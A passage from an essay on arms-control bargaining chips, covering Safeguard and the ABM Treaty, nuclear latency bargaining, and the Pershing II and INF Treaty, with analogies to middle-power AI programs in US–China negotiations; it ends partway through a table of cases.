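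An exemption might also be worth less to a fast follower in AI than it was to Britain and France, which wanted to keep weapons they already had. If a treaty restricted only models more capable than the follower's own, the follower would gain nothing from an exemption unless the treaty actually stopped progress at the frontier, which would let it catch up. Moscow was interested in British and French missiles for a similar reason, since a few dozen missiles matter more when the larger powers are making cuts. A middle power's AI program would therefore be most useful in negotiations if the United States and China had seriously decided to slow down. They would want the program included in the limits, and its government would have to decide whether to accept them or, like Britain and France in 1982, insist that other countries had no say over its program.

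## How is a bargaining chip supposed to work?

A government that builds a bargaining chip means to trade it away, which Britain and France never did with their nuclear weapons. It starts a program that would hurt a rival, and once the rival fears the finished product, the government offers to stop or accept a limit in exchange for a concession. The concession might be a matching limit on the rival's weapons, or something unrelated such as fuel, money or a promise of protection. A government with an AI program would presumably offer to halt or cap the training of its models.

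The government has to build first because rivals seldom make concessions in return for restraint they already enjoy. In *The Lost Art of the Bargaining Chip?*, Cooper (2025) criticizes a plan to eliminate tactical nuclear weapons proposed by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. Under the plan, the United States would promise to develop no new ones, withdraw those it keeps in allied countries, and then negotiate with Russia. Cooper, a former Pentagon arms-control official, thinks this order is backwards because the first two steps are concessions that the United States could have traded in the negotiations.

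*Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization* (Woolf, 2020) identifies a problem with building first in the usual account of American missile defenses around 1970. Some analysts say the program helped because it showed Moscow that the United States was committed, while others say it helped because the United States could trade it away. Woolf, a former congressional analyst, objects that one weapon could not be both a commitment and an expendable chip. A rival has no reason to make an offer if it thinks the owner is committed, and if it thinks the weapon is expendable, it can wait for the owner to cancel it without getting anything in return.

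The two can be reconciled if the owner commits to finishing the weapon unless it gets a deal. Thomas Schelling, an economist and a founder of arms-control theory, once hoped for such an understanding on missile defense, as he recalled in his essay *What Went Wrong With Arms Control?* (winter 1985/86, reprinted in Foreign Affairs' *A New Cold War?*, 2018). The United States would "proceed at full speed unless the Soviets stopped in their tracks", but would happily save the money if they did. Such a commitment is believable only if the owner wants the weapon enough to finish it but wants the concession more.

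### A model with invented numbers

Suppose that the finished program would be worth *v* to its owner and that finishing it would cost a further *d*. The rival's concession is worth *g* to the owner and costs the rival *k*. The finished program would harm the rival by *h*. A trade then depends on three conditions:

- The rival pays only if *h* exceeds *k*, because otherwise it would rather live with the weapon.
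- The rival believes the threat only if *v* exceeds *d*, because otherwise the owner would lose by finishing.
- The owner trades only if *v* minus *d* is below *g*, because otherwise it would rather have the weapon.

Suppose *d* = 2, *g* = 8, *k* = 6 and *h* = 10 (invented numbers in arbitrary units). The rival is willing to trade because *h* is greater than *k*. The chip works only if *v* is between 2 and 10. Below 2 the threat is a bluff, and above 10 the weapon is too valuable to trade on these terms. Woolf's two descriptions apply outside this range.

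Now suppose that *v* is 9. Before completion, the owner would net only 7 by finishing the weapon, so it trades the program for a concession worth 8. Once it has spent the 2, it has a weapon worth 9 and refuses the same concession. The owner may have been sincere when it called the program a bargaining chip. It values the weapon no more than before, but giving it up no longer saves the cost of finishing it.

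The same arithmetic applies at other stages. If the program were still in research, with 5 left to spend, the range would be higher:

| Stage (invented numbers) | Cost still to come | Values of *v* at which the chip works |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 5 | 5 to 13 |
| Partly built | 2 | 2 to 10 |
| Finished | 0 | 0 to 8 |

Spending money therefore makes a threat more believable when the owner doesn't care much for the weapon, but makes a trade less likely when the owner cares a lot. A program worth 4 is a poor bargaining chip at the research stage and becomes a good one later, while a program worth 9 is a good chip until it is finished.

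The model simplifies in ways that matter in practice. It fixes the size of the concession, but a rival facing a harm of 10 might give up more than 6, so a late deal is still possible if the rival concedes more. The model also assumes that, when deciding whether to finish the weapon, the owner doesn't expect to trade it away afterwards. An owner that does expect to might put 2 into finishing a weapon worth only 1, in order to trade it for a concession worth 8. This benefits the owner only if the rival is still willing to trade. The usual example of a trade after completion is the Pershing II missiles, which NATO deployed in 1983 and the United States gave up by treaty four years later.

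The rival may also have a less demanding remedy than a concession. If it can cancel the harm by giving up 4, it will not give up 6 in a deal. Woolf points out that a state in the weaker position can usually do something other than negotiate, and that the Soviet Union often expanded some forces while agreeing to limit others. The rival must also trust the owner to stop. With these numbers, it should concede only if it is more than 60 percent sure that the owner will keep its word, since it is giving up 6 to avoid a loss of 10.

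Finally, the rival cannot see *v*. It has to guess from the owner's behavior, including what its legislature is willing to fund.

### Safeguard and its purposes

The United States tested all this with Safeguard, an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system of nuclear-armed interceptors meant to destroy incoming missiles. The purpose of American ABM defense changed several times. According to Woolf, the original aim was to protect the whole country from a Soviet attack, but this proved too expensive and technically difficult. In 1967 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara announced a thin defense of American cities against Chinese missiles instead. In 1969 President Nixon replaced that plan with Safeguard, which was designed mainly to protect American missile silos and bomber bases.

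*The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) describes a dispute within the Nixon administration over how much Safeguard was worth. Melvin Laird, the defense secretary, and his deputy, David Packard, wanted a dozen sites. They believed American strengths in electronics and computing would eventually produce a defense far better than anything the Soviet Union could build. William Rogers, the secretary of state, and Gerard Smith, the chief arms-control negotiator, thought any deployment would upset the nuclear balance and wanted to ban missile defenses as soon as possible. So *v* was high for the Pentagon and probably negative for the State Department.

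*America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of the defense official Paul Nitze, says Safeguard was mainly meant to provide leverage in the coming Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. Nitze lobbied Congress for the system and then represented the Pentagon at the talks. Leverage was certainly among his reasons, but the claim that it was the system's main purpose is hard to reconcile with Maurer's account of Laird and Packard, who kept trying to secure more of the system in the negotiations.

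The Senate nearly killed Safeguard on 6 August 1969. Senator Margaret Chase Smith proposed an amendment to stop all work on it while allowing research on other missile defenses, and senators split 50 to 50, according to Voteview's record of the roll call. The tie was enough to defeat the amendment, as Time's *Moving Ahead, Nixon Style* explained. Vice President Spiro Agnew's vote, which histories often describe as saving the program, only made the result 50 to 51. A second amendment, which would have allowed research on Safeguard but barred its deployment, lost 49 to 51 the same day. Senator Edmund Muskie had supported that idea in a statement in the Congressional Record because he thought a working defense was possible but feared the consequences of deploying one too early.

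Laird and Packard at the Pentagon concluded from the narrow vote that Congress would not pay for twelve sites in the near future, so they began to favor a strict treaty that would hold the Soviet Union to whatever Congress allowed the United States. In April 1970 the American negotiators proposed one or two sites for each side. Moscow immediately accepted low limits in principle.

The Senate held its main debate on Safeguard as a bargaining chip only after that. In the summer of 1970, the administration argued that it needed the system as something to trade. Some members of Congress thought research money would be enough to support the negotiators. Others replied that the United States would have nothing to exchange for limits on Soviet defenses unless it was committed to deploying the system. The second group won on 12 August, when the Senate voted 52 to 47 to reject an amendment that would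 have removed $322.2 million for additional sites. According to a White House diary entry from the Nixon Library (1970), the margin was better than expected.

The timing is awkward for the administration's argument, because it was asking for a larger bargaining chip four months after the Soviets had agreed to the basic trade. The administration could fairly have answered that the talks also covered offensive missiles, on which there was no agreement. Nitze wanted to trade limits on Safeguard for limits on the SS-9, a Soviet missile much larger than the American Minuteman III. He warned that if Congress cut Safeguard after a first agreement, Moscow would have no reason to make concessions in a second.

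Success in Congress made the chip harder to trade. The 1970 debate suggested that senators might fund more sites if these protected only missile fields in the Midwest, and Laird and Packard began to regret the April offer. In 1971 the Pentagon insisted on a treaty allowing four American sites for every Soviet one. The negotiators spent most of a year on this demand and fell back to two for one, while the Soviet side held out for equal numbers. The Pentagon then proposed a new system with thousands of short-range interceptors beside the silos, and wanted to limit the Soviet Union to its single site around Moscow. Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, had already decided that Moscow would accept only equality, and they overruled the Pentagon. In the model's terms, *v* rose once the money looked likely, and some of the chip's owners no longer wanted to trade it on terms their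 own government had proposed.

Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the ABM Treaty on 26 May 1972, after two and a half years of negotiations. It banned nationwide missile defenses and allowed each country two sites with up to 100 launchers each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. The Soviet Union kept its defenses around Moscow, which still operate. The United States kept a Safeguard site near Grand Forks, North Dakota, which became fully operational in October 1975. Congress voted to close it that autumn, and it shut down early in 1976. Woolf, who dates its brief operation to 1974, says it proved not to be cost-effective.

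Laird and Packard did not think they had given up missile defense for good. The treaty allowed some testing and further research, and either country could withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake. Maurer shows that American officials insisted on the withdrawal clause over Soviet objections, and that the Pentagon saw the treaty as a way to hold back Soviet defenses until Congress would pay for American ones. The United States did not withdraw until 2002, so the treaty limited American defenses for thirty years, much longer than the Pentagon had intended.

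### Did Safeguard buy the treaty?

Woolf doubts that Safeguard led the Soviets to agree to limits, though she accepts that it may have, since nobody can rerun the talks without it. Soviet leaders probably knew how little support the system had in the Senate and may have discounted it. They may also have worried about whether missile defenses were affordable or would work, in which case they might have agreed to limits even if Congress had cancelled Safeguard. More generally, she complains that people who believe in negotiating from strength start from a treaty and look back for military spending to explain it.

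The Nitze biography supports her point about Soviet knowledge, describing Soviet negotiators as keen observers of American politics who adjusted their tactics to the weak support in Congress. The superpowers also had other reasons to agree. Cameron treats the 1972 agreements partly as a response to growing impatience in both the Western and Soviet blocs with the cost of the Cold War.

Cooper reads the same events as a success for leverage. In 1967 President Johnson proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union freeze their nuclear forces and give up missile defenses, and Moscow refused. The United States then pressed ahead with its own defense and with MIRVs, missiles carrying several warheads that can each hit a different target. Less than five years after its refusal, Moscow signed a treaty limiting missile defenses. Cooper finds the sequence too striking to attribute to chance.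 He adds that Mikhail Gorbachev's rise, which Woolf and others use to explain the treaties of 1987 and 1991, cannot explain one signed in 1972. He concedes that the evidence is circumstantial and that leverage is never the only influence.

Cooper also says that in the late 1960s the United States was ahead in nuclear weapons and proposed a freeze, which the Soviet Union rejected because it was catching up. By the early 1980s the Soviet Union was ahead and liked the idea of a freeze, but the United States refused. Cooper admits that this account is greatly simplified, but it is good evidence that governments judge a proposed limit by whether they are gaining or losing ground. It is weaker evidence that a government can build a particular weapon and exchange it for the limit it wants.

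The timing supports Cooper on one point and Woolf on another. Moscow agreed to talks in 1968, after the Johnson administration had announced its missile defense but before Safeguard existed, so the earlier program might have helped to start the negotiations. The money the Senate approved in August 1970 cannot have persuaded Moscow to accept low limits on defenses, because Moscow had already accepted them. At most, the money kept Moscow from backing out or asking for more.

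MIRVs may have mattered more than Safeguard. By Cooper's account, they gave the attacker a decisive advantage over the defender, and the Soviet Union needed five more years to match them. This made the Soviet lead in missile defense less valuable, so the Soviet Union had less to lose by accepting limits. But the 1972 agreements did not restrict MIRVs, so if MIRVs persuaded the Soviet Union to accept limits, the United States got its leverage from a weapon it did not trade away.

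Even so, Safeguard was probably of some use. Kenneth Rush, the deputy secretary of defense, called the system a "catalyst" for the agreement when he visited the North Dakota site in September 1972, according to the U.S. Army's *Senate ratifies ABM Treaty*, though he had an obvious interest in saying so. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that Nixon would have had a harder time asking for equal limits if he had no system of his own to limit, since the Soviet Union already had a working defense around Moscow.

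### Bargaining with an unfinished bomb

States without nuclear weapons have also bargained by threatening to build them. In *Atomic Leverage*, Volpe (2017), a political scientist at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, examines how far along such a state should be. Volpe argues that it has to convince the United States that it is willing to build the bomb if its demands go unmet and equally willing to stop if they are met. As the state gets closer to a bomb, it can make the threat more easily but has more difficulty promising to stop.

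A state that has made little progress toward a nuclear weapon can't credibly threaten to build one, because it might fail or lose interest. Once it has nearly finished, the threat is credible, but Washington will suspect that it plans to complete the weapon whatever agreement it signs. To remove that suspicion, it would have to admit inspectors, dismantle equipment or make some other major sacrifice. The best bargaining position is therefore in the middle. Volpe finds that this "sweet spot" consistently corresponds to the ability to produce fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium needed for a nuclear explosion. New Books Network's summary of his 2023 book, *Leveraging Latency*, reports the same finding.

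In the model above, the upper limit exists because the owner of a finished weapon would rather keep what it has paid for than trade it. In Volpe's theory, the limit comes when the rival stops believing the owner's promise, even though the owner may still want to trade. A program close to completion can run into both problems.

He derives these expectations from the theory, works out where the sweet spot should lie in a real nuclear program, and tests them in historical studies of South Korea, Japan and North Korea. South Korea tried to acquire a plutonium capability in the early 1970s to stop the United States withdrawing its troops. It had no plant for extracting plutonium and tried to buy one from France, but cancelled the purchase in 1976 under American pressure. Japan threatened to keep its civilian nuclear program free of restrictions while it sought the return of Okinawa, which the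 United States had occupied since 1945. It got Okinawa back in 1972, though the United States had other reasons to keep an important ally content.

North Korea comes closest to the textbook sequence. In the early 1990s it threatened to produce plutonium for weapons unless the United States helped with its energy supply. Under a 1994 agreement, it froze its plutonium program in return for fuel oil and a promise of two new reactors. In 2002 American officials confronted it with evidence that it was secretly enriching uranium, and the agreement collapsed. North Korea bargained for concessions again in later talks, but it tested a bomb in 2006, and any promise to stop has been harder to believe since.

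Volpe's introduction mentions several other attempts. Italy used the threat to seek more military help within NATO. Saudi Arabia promised in 2015 to match Iran's uranium enrichment, hoping for a defense treaty and conventional weapons from Washington. A program can also become a bargaining chip even if it wasn't started as one. Libya developed its enrichment program in secret, with no plan to trade it away, but gave it up in 2003 for relief from sanctions. Other governments can also mistake a weapons program for a bargaining chip. In June 1979 State Department officials thought that Pakistan might be after a bargaining chip and might stop short of a weapon if offered enough in return, but Pakistan went on to test nuclear weapons in 1998.

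Three detailed cases cannot establish how often the strategy works, and all three states were bargaining with the United States. It cared about the spread of nuclear weapons far more than it feared an attack by Japan or South Korea, so even a small ally's program mattered to it. Other countries may be harder to alarm. But the cases do support Volpe's central claim that a weapon can affect negotiations before it exists. They also suggest that a government that wants to trade away its program should make its offer early, since further progress may reduce what it can get in return.

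### Schelling's complaint

Schelling's essay is about what happens when governments take this reasoning too far. He wrote that it often looked "as if it is the arms negotiations that are driving the arms race". His example was the American plan to buy 50 MX missiles, which was justified as a means to arms control. He had the impression that Washington felt obliged to buy them to show that it was determined to match or exceed the Soviet Union in every category of weapon.

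Schelling's objection applies most strongly to weapons that the owner would not otherwise want. A government can fund a weapon that isn't worth its cost because the weapon is also said to help in negotiations. If the talks fail, the government has paid for something it did not need. The rival can reason the same way, and both may end up with weapons that neither would have bought for their own sake. In another passage, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *What Went Wrong with Arms Control?* (2013), Schelling complained about "matching enemy capabilities whether we like them or not".

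Schelling preferred to ask which weapons made war more likely. By that standard, the ABM Treaty was a good agreement whether or not Safeguard had helped bring it about. Missile defenses might work better against weakened retaliation from an enemy already under attack than against a full strike, so a country that had them would be tempted to attack first. They would also lead both sides to build more missiles. Schelling credited the treaty to fifteen years of thinking about these dangers, some of it by people who later joined the government. In this third explanation of the treaty, each side wanted to stop and needed only to know that the other would.

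Schelling also thought that governments could often restrain each other without a treaty or a chip. For example, both superpowers were still keeping within the limits of a 1979 agreement that the United States had never ratified. In the 1960s he had seen no need for a formal treaty on missile defenses, but he later decided that the treaty had one advantage. It put an end to the idea of missile defenses in the United States, "especially in the Congress". A treaty gives opponents of a bargaining chip a way to stop the supporters it has gained at home.

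In the essay, Schelling called the 1972 treaty "the end point of successful arms control", but within two years of the essay's publication the superpowers had agreed to scrap all their land-based intermediate-range missiles, including the Pershing II.

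## Did the Pershing II missiles bring about the INF Treaty?

The United States began installing Pershing II missiles in West Germany in late 1983. Four years later, under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, it agreed to destroy them, and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy the SS-20 missiles that had first alarmed NATO. The Pershing II looks like the clearest case of a weapon that worked as a bargaining chip, and Soviet evidence suggests that it did make Moscow want a deal. But Washington had offered roughly the same deal since 1981, and the Soviet Union accepted it only under Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted other things that a treaty could bring.

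### From the SS-20 to the treaty

In 1976, the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach the capitals of western Europe from Soviet territory. NATO had no comparable missile in Europe. If SS-20s struck West Germany, the United States might have to respond with its long-range missiles and so invite an attack on American cities. European governments doubted that it would take that risk. They called the problem "decoupling", because it could separate Europe's defense from America's.

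On 12 December 1979 NATO's foreign and defense ministers adopted the dual-track approach. Their communiqué (NATO, 1979) announced the deployment of 108 launchers for Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles. Each of the 572 missiles would carry a single warhead. The United States would also propose talks on equal limits for both sides. According to Cooper, NATO put off deployment until 1983 to leave time for these talks. The ministers said that success in the talks could "modify the scale" of what NATO needed, but they did not promise to cancel anything.

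Moscow at first refused to talk, but relented in less than a year. Woolf describes its opening offer as a freeze that would have let it keep every SS-20 already in place while NATO deployed nothing. In November 1981 President Reagan proposed the "zero option", which would cancel all the NATO missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its SS-20s and two older types. Moscow rejected it. The following summer the chief American negotiator, Paul Nitze, suggested a compromise to his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, during a walk outside Geneva. According to *A Walk in the Woods, 1981–1984*, a chapter of the Nitze biography, he suggested limiting the cruise missiles and giving up the Pershing II in return for sharp Soviet cuts. Neither government accepted the compromise.

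The American missiles began to arrive in November 1983, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks. They resumed in March 1985 but made little progress until the following year. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to remove the missiles from Europe and keep 100 warheads each elsewhere. But Gorbachev would sign only if Reagan also accepted limits on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the American missile defense research program, and Reagan would not. Gorbachev dropped that condition in February 1987. In April he offered to give up shorter-range missiles as well, and in July he gave up the 100 warheads in Asia. The two leaders signed the treaty in Washington on 8 December.

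It banned all land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, whether or not they carried nuclear warheads. National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019), a collection of declassified records, gives the number of missiles that each side destroyed:

| | Intermediate-range | Shorter-range | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 889 | 957 | 1,846 |
| United States | 677 | 169 | 846 |

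Woolf puts the Soviet total lower, at about 1,750. The archive's figures are probably right, because they add up to the 2,692 missiles that the historian Kieninger says the two countries had destroyed by June 1991. The Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States, and many more warheads.

### The case that deployment worked

Cooper argues that Moscow began to negotiate seriously because it had failed to stop the deployment. Until late 1983 it could encourage the large protest movements in western Europe and hope that NATO governments would back down, which was easier than agreeing to a treaty. It lost that option when the governments held firm. In January 1985, with the deployments nearing completion, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, agreed to new talks with the American secretary of state, George Shultz. Gorbachev did not become leader until March,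 so his rise cannot explain the decision to return to negotiations.

Several American officials told Cooper the same thing in interviews. Ronald Lehman, who had worked on the National Security Council staff, said that the Soviets "began to get serious in 1985", even before the change of leader. Elaine Bunn, who worked on the negotiations at two agencies, called the deployments "absolutely essential". These officials helped to run the policy and had every reason to think well of it. Their accounts are good evidence of how Soviet diplomats behaved in the negotiations, but they had no direct knowledge of why the Politburo, the Soviet leadership's inner committee, had sent those diplomats back.

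Better support comes from people who studied or sat on the Politburo. In *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, Zubok writes that its members already wanted to resume talks by the time Gorbachev took power, and that they were particularly worried about SDI and the Pershing missiles. *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* quotes Gorbachev calling the Pershing II "a gun pressed to our temple" while he was preparing for a summit. He used nearly the same image in an interview published by the Gorbachev Foundation (2012), and said the Soviet leadership had concluded that its own missile deployment was a mistake because it let the Americans bring in the Pershing II. If he remembered correctly, the American missiles changed how Moscow valued the SS-20.

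Much of the Pershing II's bargaining value came from an ability it may not have had. Gorbachev said it could reach Moscow in five minutes. The historian Geiger records that the West German government always maintained that the missile's range was only 1,800 to 2,000 kilometers, too short to reach the Soviet capital. Some American specialists also thought Soviet fears were unfounded, but Soviet leaders never believed them or the West Germans.

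### Woolf's objections and the Soviet records

Woolf answers that Soviet leaders before Gorbachev reacted to the missiles by leaving the talks, and that nothing suggests the missiles would have been enough without him. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington at the time, gives her some support, writing in his memoirs that Reagan's belligerence "backfired." Cooper can reply that the walkout lasted only sixteen months, but agreeing to talk in January 1985 was a much smaller step than agreeing to scrap every SS-20, which came more than two years later.

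In those two years Moscow could probably have got rid of the Pershing II on Reagan's 1981 terms, but it tried to get limits on SDI as part of the bargain. Maynard Glitman, who led the American INF negotiators, describes the Soviet position in *The INF Treaty, Part II* (2016), an oral history from ADST, an association that interviews American diplomats. The Soviets first linked the missiles to SDI, dropped the link in 1985, restored it in January 1986, dropped it again in February, restored it at Reykjavik, and dropped it for good in February 1987. If Moscow had feared the Pershing II above everything else, it would hardly have delayed the missile's removal to seek limits on a research program.

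The last of these decisions is the best documented. On 25 February 1987 Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest advisers, sent him a long memorandum in favor of a separate INF treaty, and the Politburo agreed the next day. According to the National Security Archive, Yakovlev argued from Reagan's weakness after the Iran-Contra scandal, not from Soviet security. He said only a major Soviet initiative could produce any agreement before Reagan left office. Moscow was also about to resume nuclear testing, which would look bad in Europe, and a dramatic offer would distract from it. Gorbachev saw an INF deal as the way to get the treaty he mainly wanted, one halving long-range weapons, but he did not get that treaty while Reagan was president.

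The Soviet military had a different reason to want nuclear weapons out of Europe. Savranskaya and Blanton describe General Staff studies from 1968 and 1972 that found armies could not advance even 50 kilometers a day across a nuclear battlefield, although official doctrine called for 150. A nuclear war would waste the Soviet advantage in tanks and troops. In 1985 Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, drew up a plan to abolish all nuclear weapons in stages, beginning with the missiles in Europe. One of his arms-control experts later said that if the Americans had accepted it, the Soviet Union could have made full use of its conventional superiority. By this reasoning, giving up the SS-20 was no great loss. The missile had never had a strong political rationale either. A Central Committee official told American interviewers that the defense minister and the party secretaries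 for defense and the arms industry had decided on it by themselves, without expert advice and under heavy pressure from the factories.

Gorbachev then gave up more than the removal of the Pershing II required. In April 1987 Shultz insisted that the treaty also cover shorter-range missiles, including the new SS-23, known in Russia as the Oka. The Soviet side had tested the Oka only to 400 kilometers, below the treaty's limit, although Soviet papers from that October put the real range of a modified Oka at up to 600 kilometers. Shultz said that if the Oka did not count, the United States would have to deploy something similar. The Americans had no such missile in Europe, so he was bargaining with a weapon that did not yet exist. Gorbachev kept Akhromeyev out of the room and conceded all 239 Okas. The defense minister, Sergei Sokolov, called the decision a "state crime". A few weeks later a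 West German amateur pilot landed a small plane beside Red Square, and Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace Sokolov.

Woolf's remaining objection is that NATO wanted new missiles whether or not the SS-20 existed, because its older nuclear weapons had too short a range to reach the Soviet Union. The 1979 communiqué supports her up to a point. In it, NATO called a commitment to deploy necessary for its own defense, but also a response to Soviet deployments and a foundation for serious talks. Washington seems to have cared most about the politics. Another National Security Archive collection shows that President Carter's administration was slow to back the missiles and eventually did so because of political and diplomatic pressures. A government with such mixed feelings about a weapon is unusually likely to trade it away in negotiations.

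On balance, Cooper is right that the Pershing II gave Soviet leaders a good reason, even before Gorbachev, to want the missiles on both sides gone. But the missile does not explain why Gorbachev accepted terms that his predecessors had refused, or why he added the Oka. He did so because he hoped for a larger settlement with Washington and was willing to overrule his generals. The Soviet General Staff's archives remain closed, so nobody can yet check how much the Pershing II frightened the military in 1983 and 1984, when that fear would have mattered most to Cooper's argument.

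### Allies that owned none of these missiles

Japan had no nuclear weapons and no place in the talks, but it changed what the United States asked for. In January 1986 Gorbachev proposed removing the missiles from Europe, which would have left Soviet SS-20 missiles in Asia pointing at Japan and China. According to the State Department, Reagan signed a directive on 4 February to consult allies about the reply. Two days later he wrote to Japan's prime minister, Yasuhiro Nakasone. The American plan at that point was to remove the SS-20s from Europe first and only halve those in Asia. Declassified papers reported by Japan Press Weekly (2018), a Japanese Communist Party publication, show that the Japanese foreign ministry told its ambassador to press for the removal of all the missiles in Asia too. On 22 February Reagan wrote again to say that he would propose this.

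American officials remembered it the same way. Two former Pentagon staff members told Cooper that strong Japanese objections had produced the worldwide ban. Edward Rowny, an arms-control adviser to Reagan, recalled in a memoir published by the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers that Nakasone had cabled the president to ask for a worldwide ban. Reagan agreed, saying "Then that's what we'll do", although Shultz argued that they might lose the treaty over it. The 1981 zero option had already demanded the end of every SS-20, so Japan may have done more to hold Washington to its original position than to give it a new one.

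Japan's success lasted only until that October, when Reagan agreed at Reykjavik to let the Soviet Union keep 100 warheads in Asia. Glitman then looked for a way to remove them, but he had nothing to trade because the United States had no comparable missiles in the region, and the idea of putting some in Alaska attracted little support. So he told his Soviet counterpart that a country seeking friends in Asia could not keep missiles aimed at the region while removing them from Europe. Glitman thinks this contradiction forced the Soviet Union to give up the missiles, and Gorbachev did announce the decision in an Indonesian newspaper. A total ban would also be easier to verify, since any missile that inspectors saw would be a violation. In December 1987 Rowny publicly credited China, Japan and South Korea with helping to secure the ban, and said Soviet officials had admitted that the three countries'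 appeals "had some effect". He may have been flattering his hosts, since he was in Beijing to brief the Chinese government, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Aide Hails Asian Role on Nuclear Treaty* reported. Even so, the Soviet Union gave up its missiles in Asia without facing comparable American missiles there.

West Germany had more to bargain with. Its chancellor in 1977, Helmut Schmidt, had started the argument that led to the dual-track decision, and NATO could not deploy the Pershing II without German soil. The country also owned 72 older Pershing IA missiles, though the United States owned their warheads. Gassert, in *West German Politics, the INF Treaty, and the Popular Dynamics of Peace*, describes how these missiles became a problem in 1987. Their range of 720 kilometers put them within the ban, and Moscow wanted them eliminated. In June, Schmidt's successor, Helmut Kohl, told parliament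 that they had never been part of the negotiations. His defense minister, Manfred Wörner, hoped to keep them as a "negotiating chip" for later talks on missiles with ranges below 500 kilometers, which in a war would fall mainly on German territory.

On 26 August Kohl announced that West Germany would dismantle the missiles once the superpowers had ratified a worldwide ban and begun to carry it out. This removed an obstacle to the treaty, but it came too late to cause Gorbachev's July offer. (Savranskaya and Blanton place the announcement before the Politburo meeting of 9 July, but the other accounts agree on August.) Reagan later wrote that he had privately pleaded with Kohl. Gassert gives more weight to German voters, who overwhelmingly favored disarmament, and to Kohl's liberal coalition partners, who sided with the opposition on the issue. Kohl also wanted to receive the East German leader,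 Erich Honecker, in September, and Moscow would not have let Honecker travel if the missiles were still in dispute.

West Germany got a popular state visit for its 72 missiles, but nothing on the short-range weapons Wörner had wanted to trade them for. The missiles gave it the power to delay a treaty, but that power brought pressure from nearly every direction, and holding out would have meant blocking an agreement most Germans wanted. A middle power whose AI models run on American chips might find itself in a similar position, with a program large enough to get in the way of a deal between Washington and Beijing but too dependent to bargain with alone.

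The Japanese case is more encouraging for states that build nothing. Japan influenced the American position because Washington valued the alliance and had asked for its opinion. But Japan had no way of holding Reagan to his promise at Reykjavik, and it would have had less influence over an administration that did not consult its allies. Both countries' experience suggests that an outsider needs a friendly government in the negotiation, rather than its own missiles, to affect an agreement.

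### Why Washington could trade the Pershing II

Four features of the 1979 decision and its aftermath made the missile easier to give up than most weapons.

From November 1981, Moscow knew what the United States wanted in return for giving up the missiles. Some former officials still suspect that Richard Perle, the Pentagon official behind the "global zero" proposal, expected the Soviets to refuse. When Gorbachev accepted, it was hard for the West to back out of its own offer. Geiger records that Margaret Thatcher, who disliked the idea of removing the missiles, told Kohl in March 1987 that Britain would support it because the West had to stick by its word.

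NATO also set a date for deploying the missiles. The deadline did not produce a deal, since Moscow spent the time trying to stop the deployment. It helped afterwards, because governments had kept to the schedule despite huge protests and Soviet leaders could no longer hope to get rid of the missiles without making concessions.

The two sides had similar weapons to give up. Zero on each side was equal by definition, however unequal the cuts, so negotiators did not need to decide how many cruise missiles were worth one bomber. Shultz relied on this principle when he demanded that the treaty cover the Oka.

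Finally, the United States was a superpower that kept thousands of other nuclear weapons. It could give up the Pershing II and remain about as safe as before, even though the bargaining model in the previous section suggests that a finished weapon is hard to trade. West German conservatives were much less willing to give it up, because they thought their country's safety depended on missiles in Europe that could reach Soviet territory. Kohl complained to Belgium's prime minister that the Americans were now repeating the peace movement's old argument that America's long-range forces were enough to deter Moscow. A middle power with only one frontier AI program would be closer to Kohl's position than to Reagan's.

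### Cooper's plan for a second attempt

Cooper wants the United States to use the same approach with Russia and China. He proposed that when New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026, Washington should load 25 to 50 more warheads onto missiles it already had. He also wanted it to continue work on a nuclear cruise missile for ships and submarines, study a new heavy long-range missile, and place more conventional medium-range missiles in Asia and Europe. At the same time, it should offer both countries a treaty with equal limits at or below current American levels, and an immediate freeze on certain new delivery systems.

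The extra warheads would be more a signal than a threat. Cooper cites estimates that Russia has 4,380 nuclear weapons to America's 3,708, and he thinks the real Russian lead may be larger. China is the harder case, because it says it will join talks only when its arsenal is on a par with those of Russia and America. An American buildup might persuade Beijing that it can never pull ahead, as Cooper hopes, or it might give China more catching up to do before it will talk. The INF talks had only two parties, so they offer little guidance on how a third would react.

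Cooper also suggests that Washington point out privately to Moscow and Beijing that an uncontrolled arms race could lead American allies without nuclear weapons to build their own. Those allies would then provide leverage for a negotiation in which they had no seat.

New START has expired without a replacement, which leaves the United States free to add the warheads. Adding them would carry out only half of Cooper's plan, which also calls for telling Russia and China what they could get by agreeing to limits. In 1979 NATO announced its missile deployment and its offer to negotiate on the same day.

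## When does a bargaining chip become a permanent program?

The United States scrapped the Pershing II, but it kept several other weapons that officials had defended as bargaining chips. In *Chips to warheads*, a June 1985 column in The Christian Science Monitor, the former Democratic senator Eugene McCarthy claimed that whatever a government brings to an arms conference as a bargaining chip usually becomes "a permanent part of the weapons system", whether the conference succeeds or fails. His examples were the MX, a large American missile with ten warheads; cruise missiles; and binary chemical weapons, which mix two ingredients in flight to make nerve gas.

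McCarthy was writing too early to know how his examples would end. The cruise missiles he described as about to go to Belgium and West Germany were ground-launched ones, which the INF Treaty eliminated. The United States stopped making binary weapons in 1990 and retired the MX in 2005. A wider set of cases is kinder to his claim:

| Program | Start | Proposed trade | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple warheads (MIRVs) | 1960s; first deployed in 1970 | A mutual ban, later limits on Soviet missiles carrying them | Unlimited in 1972; still on American submarines |
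| Safeguard missile defense | 1969 | Limits on Soviet missile defenses | Limited by treaty in 1972; closed in 1976 |
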